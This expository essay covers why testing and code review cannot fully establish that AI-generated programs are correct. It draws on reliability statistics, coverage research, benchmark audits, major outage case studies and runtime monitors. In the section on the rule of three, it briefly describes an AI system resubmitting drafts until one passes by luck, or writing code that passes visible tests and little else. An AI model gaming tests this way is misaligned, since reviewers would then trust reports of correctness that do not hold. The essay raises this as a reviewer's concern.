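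Finally, the programs in these experiments were isolated from other software, live data and real users. A reviewer can know that a function returns 9 for a particular string without knowing what happens when two copies of the program update the same file, or when a service it depends on takes a minute to reply, because those outcomes depend on things that aren't in the code being reviewed.

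## What a passed test suite shows

A reviewer who doesn't trust their own reading can run the program on some inputs and check the results. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He drew this conclusion from the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would carry out only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right.

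### More cases than anyone can try

Even with faster computers, testing many programs on every possible input is impractical. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years. Functions that accept text or files have far more possible inputs.

When a program has several threads, the order of their steps matters too. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter by reading its value and then writing back that value plus 1. The counter rises by 2 if one thread finishes before the other starts, but by only 1 if both read it before either writes. The four steps can happen in six orders, and four of those lose an addition. The program may still pass thousands of tests, because the threads run so briefly that they rarely overlap.

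The steps of two threads with 20 steps each can run in 40!/(20! × 20!), or about 1.4 × 10^11, possible orders. A third thread of 20 steps raises the number to about 5.8 × 10^26. An ordinary test doesn't control the order, so the same test on the same input can pass on one run and fail on another.

Dijkstra's remark has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every input proves a function correct when there are only a few inputs, and that tests can also complete a proof. For example, the earlier program deletes a file if `n * n % 4 == 2`. The condition depends only on the remainder when `n` is divided by 4, so testing 0, 1, 2 and 3 covers every whole number and shows that the program never deletes the file. This proof still relies mostly on reading the code, which fits Dijkstra's view that it is hopeless to establish correctness by testing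 alone, without using the program's structure.

### The rule of three

Testers can't try every input, but they can try a sample. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives in real use, and a tester draws *n* of those inputs at random, the chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is large, a clean run would be surprising. By the usual convention, we rule out any *p* that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest *p* that remains satisfies

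(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

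After a thousand passes, the failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. If the program runs a million times a day, that is 3,000 failures a day. The program may also never fail, and a thousand passes aren't enough to tell which is true. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million passes. For a suite of 20 tests, the exact formula gives a bound of about 14%.

### When the rule doesn't apply

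The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Developers usually choose tests by hand, often picking awkward cases such as an empty list. One well-chosen test can find a fault that thousands of random ones would miss, but hand-picked tests can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Attackers also break the assumption, because they search for inputs that make the program fail.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose a program crashes only on 29 February, and a tester runs a million realistic inputs on 3 March. All of them pass, but the tester has sampled only one date.

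The tests have to run, and a person or program has to judge each result correctly. *Silent Success* (2026) describes nine cases in which people thought a check established more than it did, including a release process that passed a program based on checks it had never run. In seven of the nine, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the mistake.

Finally, the calculation is for one program that passes a test at the first attempt. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied what to do when a program fails the test. Their example was the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands, a fairly modest target because the reactor had a simpler backup system. If the software handles 4,603 realistic simulated demands without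 failing, we can be 99% confident that it meets the target.

If it fails and the engineers repair it, should it simply take the same test again? Littlewood and Wright point out that even a bad system will eventually pass if it can keep retaking the test. They calculated how long the next test should be, using a slightly different statistical method under which the original test needs 4,602 demands:

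| Demand on which the first failure occurs | Further demands it must then handle without failing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

An early failure is evidence that the system is unreliable, so the next test has to be longer. After a late failure, the engineers can still count the earlier successes as some evidence of reliability. These figures assume that the repair doesn't introduce a new fault.

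An AI system that generates programs can keep submitting drafts until one passes. If each draft fails on 0.3% of inputs, about one in 20 will pass a thousand random tests by luck. A reviewer who sees only a draft that passed and applies the rule of three will be too confident in it. If the system can also see the tests, it can write a program that passes those tests and little else.

### Very low failure rates

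Some software has to fail far less often than one time in a thousand. A commonly quoted requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this isn't excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

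Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), worked out how long it would take to test such a claim. They considered a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. This means about 10^10 hours between failures on average, and a tester has to see at least one failure to measure the rate directly. The expected wait depends on how many copies run at once:

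| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would give only a very rough estimate, so a proper measurement would take longer still.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a period without failures. If that person starts with no information about the failure rate, and the program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, then the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

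*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. It must already have run for a billion hours to have a 50% chance of lasting a billion more.

One possible way round this is to repair faults as testing finds them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as the experimenters removed faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so each later one takes longer to find and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of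 the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

The developer's record also provides evidence. If a method has produced *n* programs and all of them have succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next will succeed too. For an AI system that has written ten faultless programs, the probability is 11/12, or about 92%. That is a reasonable basis for trusting it to write a photo-renaming script, but not software that controls an aircraft. The estimate also assumes that the next program is similar to the previous ten.

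One could also have several teams write the program independently and use the output that most versions agree on. This helps much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Versions from a single AI model may well share even more mistakes.

Computers have become much cheaper since 1993, and a million simulated copies would cut Butler and Finelli's wait to about 14 months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible. But they say the main doubts are then about other things, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether it judges the results correctly. They also complain that others credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they argued only that the limit depends on the system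 and on how much testing someone can afford.

Butler and Finelli also found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 16 days. A generated program that runs once a month might qualify, provided someone can produce millions of realistic inputs and check the answers.

Most generated programs don't need to be this reliable. Passing a few thousand good random tests can support a claim that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 runs, which is enough for many purposes. The argument applies when someone claims that a program is safe to run a billion times because it passed its tests.

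### Coverage

Developers often judge a test suite by its *test coverage*, the share of the program that the tests exercise. *Line coverage* is the share of lines that run in at least one test. *Branch coverage* is the share of possible outcomes at the program's decision points that occur in at least one test, so full branch coverage requires every `if` condition to be true at least once and false at least once.

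Suppose a shop gives its members 10 off any purchase, but the price must never fall below zero:

```python
def price(amount, member):
    discount = 0
    if member:
        discount = 10
    return amount - discount
```

The test `price(50, True)` correctly returns 40 and runs every line. Adding `price(50, False)`, which correctly returns 50, brings branch coverage to 100% as well. But `price(5, True)` returns −5 because the function is missing a check. Coverage doesn't reveal this because it measures only the code that is there.

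*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014) is the best-known study of whether coverage predicts a test suite's ability to find faults. In it, Inozemtseva and Holmes compared 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. They measured each suite's effectiveness using *mutants*, copies of a program with a small deliberate change, such as `<` in place of `<=`. A suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

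Suites with higher coverage caught more mutants, with a moderate to high correlation. But larger suites both cover more code and catch more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was typically only low to moderate. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021) sums this up by saying that most of the predictive value lies in the number of tests.

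Other researchers are more positive about coverage. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) argued that developers rarely compare suites and usually want to know whether the one they have is any good. Across a large set of open-source projects, the share of statements the tests ran was a better predictor of the share of mutants they caught than more elaborate coverage measures were. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reviews two further results. Kochhar and colleagues studied the development history of two large systems and found that coverage correlated moderately with effectiveness in one and strongly in the other. Chekam and colleagues found that fault detection improved significantly only once coverage was already high.

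*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (July 2026), a replication, is closer to the situation of someone reviewing generated code, because AI models wrote the tests and the researchers counted real bugs as well as mutants. The correlation between coverage and the share of real bugs found was below 0.5 on every measure when the researchers pooled all the suites, but moderate to strong when they compared the models' averages. Coverage may therefore be better for choosing a model to write tests than for judging a particular suite. These correlations don't adjust for suite size, so the fair comparison is with Inozemtseva and Holmes's moderate-to-high figure, and the new result is weaker.

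Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. Tests can't have checked a line they never ran, but even when they have run every line, the reviewer still has to find out whether they checked the results on the inputs that matter.

### Weak tests for generated code

Most evidence on how well AI systems write code comes from benchmarks that count a program as correct if it passes their tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues examined HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that was then the standard benchmark. They used their tool, EvalPlus, to produce 80 times as many tests, and GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the larger test set.

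One of the faulty programs came from ChatGPT, which had to return the elements that two lists share, in order and without repeats. Slightly simplified, it was:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    found = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    found.sort()
    return list(set(found))
```

The second line sorts the list correctly, but the third turns it back into a set, which doesn't keep the order. For the lists `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`, the function returns `[2, 3]`, which happens to be right. If both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, it returns `[8, 1, 6]`, which isn't sorted. A single test gives the function full coverage.

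Current models would rarely make this mistake, but weak tests have also affected harder benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real Python projects. In each task, a model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a *patch*, a change to the code that solves the problem. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu examined patches from three leading tools that had passed the benchmark's tests. They found that 7.8% of the patches failed the developers' own full test suite, most of which the benchmark didn't run. For 29.6% of the patches, an automatic search found inputs on which the patch behaved differently from the human solution. A difference isn't always a fault, but on inspection 28.6% of the differing patches were certainly wrong. The researchers estimate that weak tests raised the tools' reported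 success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers of some of these projects review patches as they would in their normal work. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted because they also rejected some human patches that the projects had accepted. Some of the objections were about code quality, so the result doesn't mean that half the patches were wrong. The AI systems also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and they dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

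Tests can also reject correct programs, for example by requiring an exact error message that the task never specified. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it implies that at least 16% of the 500 tasks had this fault. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a pass may partly reflect memory.

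The tests in these benchmarks at least didn't come from the model under test. An AI system that writes its own tests can build its mistakes into them, as it can with specifications. For example, it may write a test that expects `price(5, True)` to return −5. Here too, it is safer to work out the expected results from the request before looking at the program.

### Finding more faults cheaply

Testing can still be worth a reviewer's time. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* argues that even a little testing may find a real fault, whereas a partly finished proof is often of little use. A proof tool may also report a problem that can't occur. A failed test shows that something went wrong, although, as OpenAI's audit showed, the fault may be in the test itself.

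*Random testing* is the simplest way to run a large number of tests. Most faults affect many inputs, so it can find them even when a function has 2^64 possible inputs. Suppose a function of two 32-bit integers is wrong whenever the integers are equal. A random pair is equal about once in 4.3 billion tries, so at a billion tests a second, finding the fault would take about four seconds on average. At a more realistic thousand tests a second, it would take about 50 days, while someone who thought of trying two equal numbers would find it at once. If the tester draws the inputs from real use, random testing also gives a bound on the failure rate, which the other methods here don't.

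*Fuzzing* runs a program on random or damaged inputs and checks for crashes and endless loops. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and create new inputs by altering the ones that reached new code. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with a particular four bytes. Random files would pass this check about once in 4.3 billion attempts. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, a fuzzer that records which code it reaches can find each byte separately, from only 256 possibilities. Fuzzing is therefore good at reaching code that a person wouldn't think to test. It wouldn't normally detect that `price` returns −5, because that doesn't crash the program.

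*Property-based testing* can catch wrong answers of this kind. The tester writes a rule that should hold for every input, such as "the price is never negative", and a tool generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it. If the tool picks whole amounts from 0 to 99 and makes half the customers members, each test has a 5% chance of breaking the rule, so a hundred tests have a better than 99% chance of exposing the fault. Most such tools then look for a simpler failing input, which makes the cause easier to find. As with a formal specification, though, the rule may be too weak to catch every wrong answer.

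If an AI system has rewritten an existing program, a reviewer can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, without knowing the right answers. Yang and colleagues found hundreds of compiler bugs in much the same way. The method finds changes in behaviour, but it misses any fault the two versions share.

The reviewer can easily test a rule like "never deletes a file outside this folder" by running the program in a sandbox on thousands of inputs and recording every deletion. If 3,000 runs on inputs drawn from real use delete nothing outside the folder, the reviewer can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than one in 1,000 such runs would break the rule. That may be good enough for holiday photos but not for a bank's records.

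## Failures that appeared only after deployment

A sandbox test usually runs a program on its own, but a deployed program shares files, networks and users with other software. Suppose one script keeps a folder below 10 gigabytes by moving its oldest files to an archive, and another restores any file that disappears from the folder. Each works alone, but once the folder is full, together they move the same files back and forth forever, a simple case of emergent behaviour.

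A *latent defect* is a fault in running software that has not yet had a visible effect. The defect in the `price` function from the previous section is latent until a member buys something for less than 10. That defect is easy to find by reading, but one that stays harmless until the rest of the system reaches an unusual state is much harder to find.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

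On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, the e-mail service in Microsoft 365, lost access to their mailboxes, many for most of a day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect on its *gateway* servers, which receive users' connections and route them to the right service. The defect was absent from standard Windows but affected a configuration that Exchange Online used.

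A fix for an earlier problem introduced the defect. Microsoft began installing the fix in July, according to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. The fix reached servers worldwide over several weeks and ran for more than three months without visible trouble. The servers must have handled an enormous number of real connections in that time, which was good evidence that the fix worked under the conditions of those months, but not evidence that it would work under others.

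The fault was *lock contention*. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, such as a table in memory. Contention occurs when many tasks queue for the same lock. On the gateway servers, the queues grew until they exhausted the processor and memory, and the servers stopped responding.

Microsoft's load tests, which send a server heavy traffic, missed the defect because they used different traffic and weaker machines with fewer processor cores. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna as saying that contention was worse on newer machines with more cores.

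A weak machine can pass a test that a powerful one would fail. Suppose each request needs 10 milliseconds of work from one core and holds the lock for one of those milliseconds. The lock then limits any machine to 1,000 requests a second. A machine with 8 cores can process at most 800 a second, so it runs out of cores before it reaches that limit, and its testers see nothing unusual. A machine with 64 cores could process 6,400 a second without the lock. If it receives 1,500 a second, it falls behind by 500 every second, and the waiting requests fill its memory.

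### How the defect spread

Three conditions coincided on 12 November. At 01:07 UTC, Microsoft's automated systems moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meetings service, onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online. Teknófilo's *Por qué cayó Microsoft 365* traces the move to a routing problem in the eastern United States. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, so each remaining server had about 16% more work. About 15 hours after the move, North American traffic approached its daily peak.

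Microsoft says this combination was within normal operating limits and would not have caused a disruption without the defect. The defect had caused no visible disruption in the months before the combination occurred.

When a server stopped responding, the traffic system sent its users to working servers. This is the right response when one server breaks down, but here the others had the same defect. Each failure increased the load on the rest and made them more likely to fail. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If four-fifths of the servers fail and all the users keep trying to connect, each remaining server gets five times its usual load.

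Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of units so that a failure in one would not spread. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that this isolation failed because of "a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe.

The timeline combines Information Age's account of the preliminary report with El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which covers the final one.

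| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway; isolated servers begin to fail over the following hours |
| 16:20 | Engineers receive an urgent alert as Exchange Online begins to fail |
| 19:20 | They establish that the problem is missing servers, not extra traffic |
| 22:00 | Restarts and other attempted repairs have not worked |
| 13 November, 00:30 | They find that competing processes are blocking connections |
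| 07:20 | They have reversed the July change on part of the capacity |
| 16:10 | The active impact ends, after 23 hours and 50 minutes |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The engineers took more than eight hours to find what was blocking connections, and about 15 to reverse the change on even part of the system. The change was months old, so their usual tools couldn't undo it quickly. Instead, they wrote an update that restored the earlier behaviour. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. They did this in large groups because the waiting traffic had overwhelmed servers that came back earlier.

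Delivering the e-mails a day later corrected only part of the harm. El Cronista reports that Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost, but IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage led to cancelled operations in Britain's National Health Service and disrupted urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer.

### Conflicting accounts of the outage

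Press accounts differ on several points, mainly because Microsoft revised its explanation. Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365大規模障害、なぜ復旧に時間がかかった？* (2026) describes an early notice in which the company blamed a problem that a past increase in network capacity had introduced and a recent network change had exposed. The preliminary report of 15 November instead attributed the outage to the July fix.

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) follows the preliminary report and attributes the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before. The final report of 20 November attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. Early articles also give the 80% figure for the whole gateway, while El Cronista, using the final report, gives it for North America.

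The final report is the best available account, though it is Microsoft's description of its own failure. The revisions matter because even Microsoft, with far better records than any outsider, needed eight days to settle its explanation.

Microsoft ruled out any role for AI, so the outage isn't evidence that AI systems write worse code than people do. It is still relevant to AI-generated programs because the same fix would have caused the same failure if an AI had written it.

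A careful reviewer might have noticed that the fix could make tasks queue for the lock. To know whether the queue would ever matter, the reviewer would also have needed to know how many cores the servers had, what traffic they received and what happened to that traffic when a server failed. A load test on newer machines with realistic traffic would probably have exposed the contention, but it might not have exposed the failure of isolation, which was a separate fault. The individual server failures before the main outage were also a warning, but they occurred in the live system.

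### Amazon's missing addresses

Amazon's disruption of October 2025 came from two copies of a program that were each following their instructions, as the company explained in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025). DynamoDB is a database service that many companies and many of Amazon's own services use. To reach it, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and receives a list of numerical addresses.

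Amazon updated these addresses automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan listing which addresses to use. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that the work would continue if one copy failed. In simplified form, each Enactor did this:

```text
enact(plan):
    if plan is older than the one in use: stop
    for each service name:
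        replace its addresses with those in plan
    delete plans that are much older than this one
```

If only one Enactor runs at a time, this works. It never replaces a newer plan with an older one, and it deletes only plans that are no longer in use. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor became unusually slow after it had made its check. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events is Amazon's:

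| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use for DynamoDB |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 10 is new enough | | 9 |
| Is delayed | Applies plan 50 | 50 |
| Applies plan 10 | | 10 |
| | Deletes plan 10 because it is very old | None |

Deleting the plan removed every address for DynamoDB in the region, so programs couldn't open new connections to it. It also left the system in a state that the Enactors couldn't repair, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand. DynamoDB was failing for nearly three hours, and some other Amazon services for much longer.

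This fault was easier to see in the code than Microsoft's. Programmers know that a check can go out of date before the program acts on it, and a reviewer who imagined two Enactors running at once might have asked how much time could pass between the check and the action. But a reviewer who followed the steps of only one Enactor would have found nothing wrong.

An ordinary test would probably have missed it too. One Enactor had to be slow enough for its plan to become very old, and the other had to start deleting old plans at just the wrong moment. As with the two threads that share a counter, repeating the test doesn't help much if the dangerous order almost never occurs. A *model checker*, which explores every possible order of steps in a simplified model of a system, could have found the fault if the model allowed for long delays and included the deletion step.

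### Old code on one of Knight's servers

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, described what happened in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight had written new code so that its customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day. The code went into a system that split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It replaced an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused Power Peg's *flag*, a marker that tells the system how to treat an order.

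A technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. The same flag therefore had two meanings:

```text
on seven servers:
    if the flag is set: use the new programme

on the eighth server:
    if the flag is set: use Power Peg
```

Power Peg was defective by then. It had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the system and didn't retest Power Peg. The feature would now keep sending orders even after it had filled the customer's order. This defect had no effect for seven years because nothing activated the feature.

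While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight's engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this made the problem worse because Power Peg was then active on those servers too.

Understanding every line of the new code, or testing it, wouldn't have shown that it was missing from one of the eight servers. A simple comparison of the software on all eight would have. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation. Before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

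The systems that companies use to install and reverse changes can also have latent defects. MSPoweruser's *Posts root cause analysis* (2020) reprints Microsoft's explanation of an outage in September 2020, when many people couldn't sign in to its services. A latent defect in the deployment system sent an update meant for an internal test group straight to customers. The defect also corrupted the records needed to undo the update automatically, so engineers had to undo it manually.

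### Failures that outlast their cause

In a *metastable failure*, a trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

Repeated requests often make an overload worse. Suppose users' programs send each request to a service once more if they don't get an answer in time. When the service is so badly overloaded that every request waits too long, it receives each one twice.

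| New requests per second | Total load if the service is keeping up | Total load if it is already overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400, so it stays healthy | 800, so it recovers |
| 700 | 700, so it stays healthy | 1,400, so it stays overloaded |
| 1,100 | 1,100, so it becomes overloaded | 2,200, so it stays overloaded |

The service can run normally for years at 700 new requests a second. But if a brief surge overloads it, it stays overloaded even after new requests return to 700 a second. It recovers only if new requests fall below 500 a second or users' programs stop repeating their requests.

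These numbers are invented, but real services can also work or fail at the same rate of new requests, depending on what happened earlier. A load test at 700 requests a second would pass however long it lasted, unless the tester also added a surge. Reading the service's code wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the instruction to retry is in the users' programs, where it looks sensible.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) reports 22 metastable failures, identified from public incident reports, at 11 organisations ranging from small companies to the largest cloud providers. At least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures.

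About 45% of the triggers were engineering errors, such as a faulty configuration or a latent bug, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. Nearly half the incidents had more than one trigger. Repeated requests helped sustain more than half of them. Engineers most often recovered by reducing load, for example by refusing some requests.

The researchers also built small systems in which they could deliberately produce metastable failures. This makes their explanation more convincing than incident reports alone would, and shows that engineers can test for these failures once they know to look for them.

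EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers, has a manager that keeps a temporary lease on each physical machine. During Amazon's 2025 disruption, many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB returned, the manager started renewing so many leases at once that the renewals timed out before finishing and went back in the queue. It made no progress until engineers limited its incoming work and restarted parts of it. It had recovered all its leases by 5:28 a.m. Pacific time, about three hours after engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses.

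The Microsoft outage is a less clear example of a metastable failure. Returning servers failed again under the waiting traffic, as they would in a metastable failure, but the underlying cause, the July defect, was still present. We can't tell from this case alone whether the servers would have stayed down if the defect had been removed.

### Mechanisms and rates

The Microsoft outage shows that three months of trouble-free use doesn't rule out a serious defect. But incident reports can't establish how likely another program is to fail in this way.

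Huang and colleagues' figure of four out of 15 is a share of major outages, not of programs or changes, so it doesn't show how often programs or changes cause such outages. Two companies could publish identical-looking reports on ten severe outages caused by software changes, even if one had made a million changes over the same period and the other 1,000. The rate of severe outages would be one in 100,000 changes at the first company and one in 100 at the second.

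Severe failures are more likely to become public. Microsoft, Amazon and Knight had to explain their failures because many people noticed or a regulator investigated. A small failure that an engineer fixes in ten minutes rarely leads to a public report, so the famous cases probably make failures look harder to correct than they usually are.

A company's internal records reduce this bias. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) covers 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, including ones that never made the news. About 40% came from faults in code or configuration, and the other 60% came from infrastructure, deployment or services Teams depended on. This suggests that even a perfect review of Teams' own code would have missed the causes of many of its severe incidents. Engineers ended nearly 80% of the incidents without fixing code or configuration, so a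 long emergency repair like the one in November 2026 isn't typical. But the sample covers one product and again includes only severe incidents, so it doesn't give a failure rate per change.

### Failures of operation or of prediction?

A defender of code review could object that the companies made mistakes in running these programs, not in predicting what they would do. Microsoft tested on the wrong machines, Amazon let a slow process act on an outdated check, and Knight forgot to update a server. On this view, the programs did what their instructions implied, and the companies needed better procedures.

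The objection is right about the theory. None of these cases required anyone to answer an undecidable question, and in each one a particular check would probably have caught the fault, so they don't support the idea that such failures are unpredictable in principle.

There is also evidence that many serious failures have fairly ordinary causes. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues examined 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems. They could reproduce almost all of them with three machines or fewer. For 58% of the catastrophic failures, simple tests of the error-handling code would have found the underlying fault. A reviewer who assumes that every serious failure needs a rare coincidence will neglect some simple, useful tests.

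But the distinction doesn't show that reading the code lets a person predict its effects. Someone who approves a program wants to know what will happen when it runs. At Microsoft, that depended on the servers' cores and traffic; at Amazon, on the timing of another process; and at Knight, on what was installed on the eighth server. Better procedures would have helped largely by supplying this information.

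The right check is also much easier to identify after a failure. Suppose a system has 30 conditions that can each be normal or unusual, such as a slow disk or a missing server, which gives more than a billion possible combinations. Testing every set of up to three unusual conditions takes only 4,525 tests, which a company could automate, but those tests can miss a failure that needs four. Covering every set of four takes another 27,405 tests. The tester also has to think of the 30 conditions beforehand.

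How much this matters depends on where the program runs. A script that an AI system writes to rename photos on one laptop interacts with little else, so reading it and testing it on a copy of the folder may be enough. If the same AI system writes a change for thousands of shared servers, the reviewer also needs to know what they are running, how much spare capacity they have, and what happens to their traffic when some of them stop.

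## Limiting and undoing a program's effects while it runs

A person who can't predict what a program will do can still limit any damage it does. They can restrict what the program can access, stop it when it attempts something forbidden, or reverse what it did.

The Goldbach program deletes `report.txt` only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Nobody knows whether it is, but a user can still protect the file by running the program under a *runtime monitor*, which watches a running program and blocks forbidden operations as the program attempts them. If the conjecture is true, the program never tries to delete the file, and if it is false, the monitor blocks the attempt.

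A monitor can enforce a rule even when it is undecidable whether a program will obey it. The monitor only has to compare the program's next step with the rule, whereas a checker has to work out everything the program might ever do.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what monitors of this kind can achieve. His monitor sees each step a program is about to take, and stops the program if that step would break the rule. It doesn't know what the program will do later or what it would have done with a different input. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

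- Each run keeps or breaks the rule by itself, whatever the program would do on other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Let *G*(*σ*) mean that the run *σ* keeps the rule, let *σ*[..*i*] be its first *i* steps, and let *τσ* be a finite run *τ* followed by *σ*. The second and third conditions are then

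not *G*(*τ*) ⇒ not *G*(*τσ*), for every *σ*;

not *G*(*σ*) ⇒ not *G*(*σ*[..*i*]), for some *i*.

Rules that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*, which require that some particular bad thing never happens.

"Never write outside this folder" is one. Suppose a script that tidies holiday photos makes its 5,000th write to a different folder. That run has broken the rule whatever happens on other runs, no later step changes the fact, and the violation happened at a definite point. A monitor can prevent it:

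```text
before each write:
    work out which file the write would change
    if that file is outside /photos/holiday: stop the program
    otherwise: let the write go ahead
```

The second line takes some care. The path `/photos/holiday/../taxes.pdf` begins with the right folder, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so the file is outside it. The script might also use another program to write the file. Schneider warns that whoever writes a rule has to identify every way of performing the forbidden action, including obscure ones.

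The rule "eventually answers every request" fails the third condition. However long a request has waited, the program hasn't yet broken the rule, because it might still answer. A run that never answers does break the rule, but at no particular point, so there is never a right moment to step in. Stopping the program would guarantee that the request goes unanswered.

A deadline is of limited help. A monitor can enforce "answers within a million steps" by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit, but the person who made the request still gets no answer. "Answers within ten seconds" is also a safety property, but Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

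The rule that a published report must not depend on a secret fails the first condition, because nobody can tell from a single report whether a different secret would have changed it. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example that a program must not send any message after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read a file. The rule stops the program from sending out what it has just read, but it also blocks harmless messages, and a strict enough rule would block everything.

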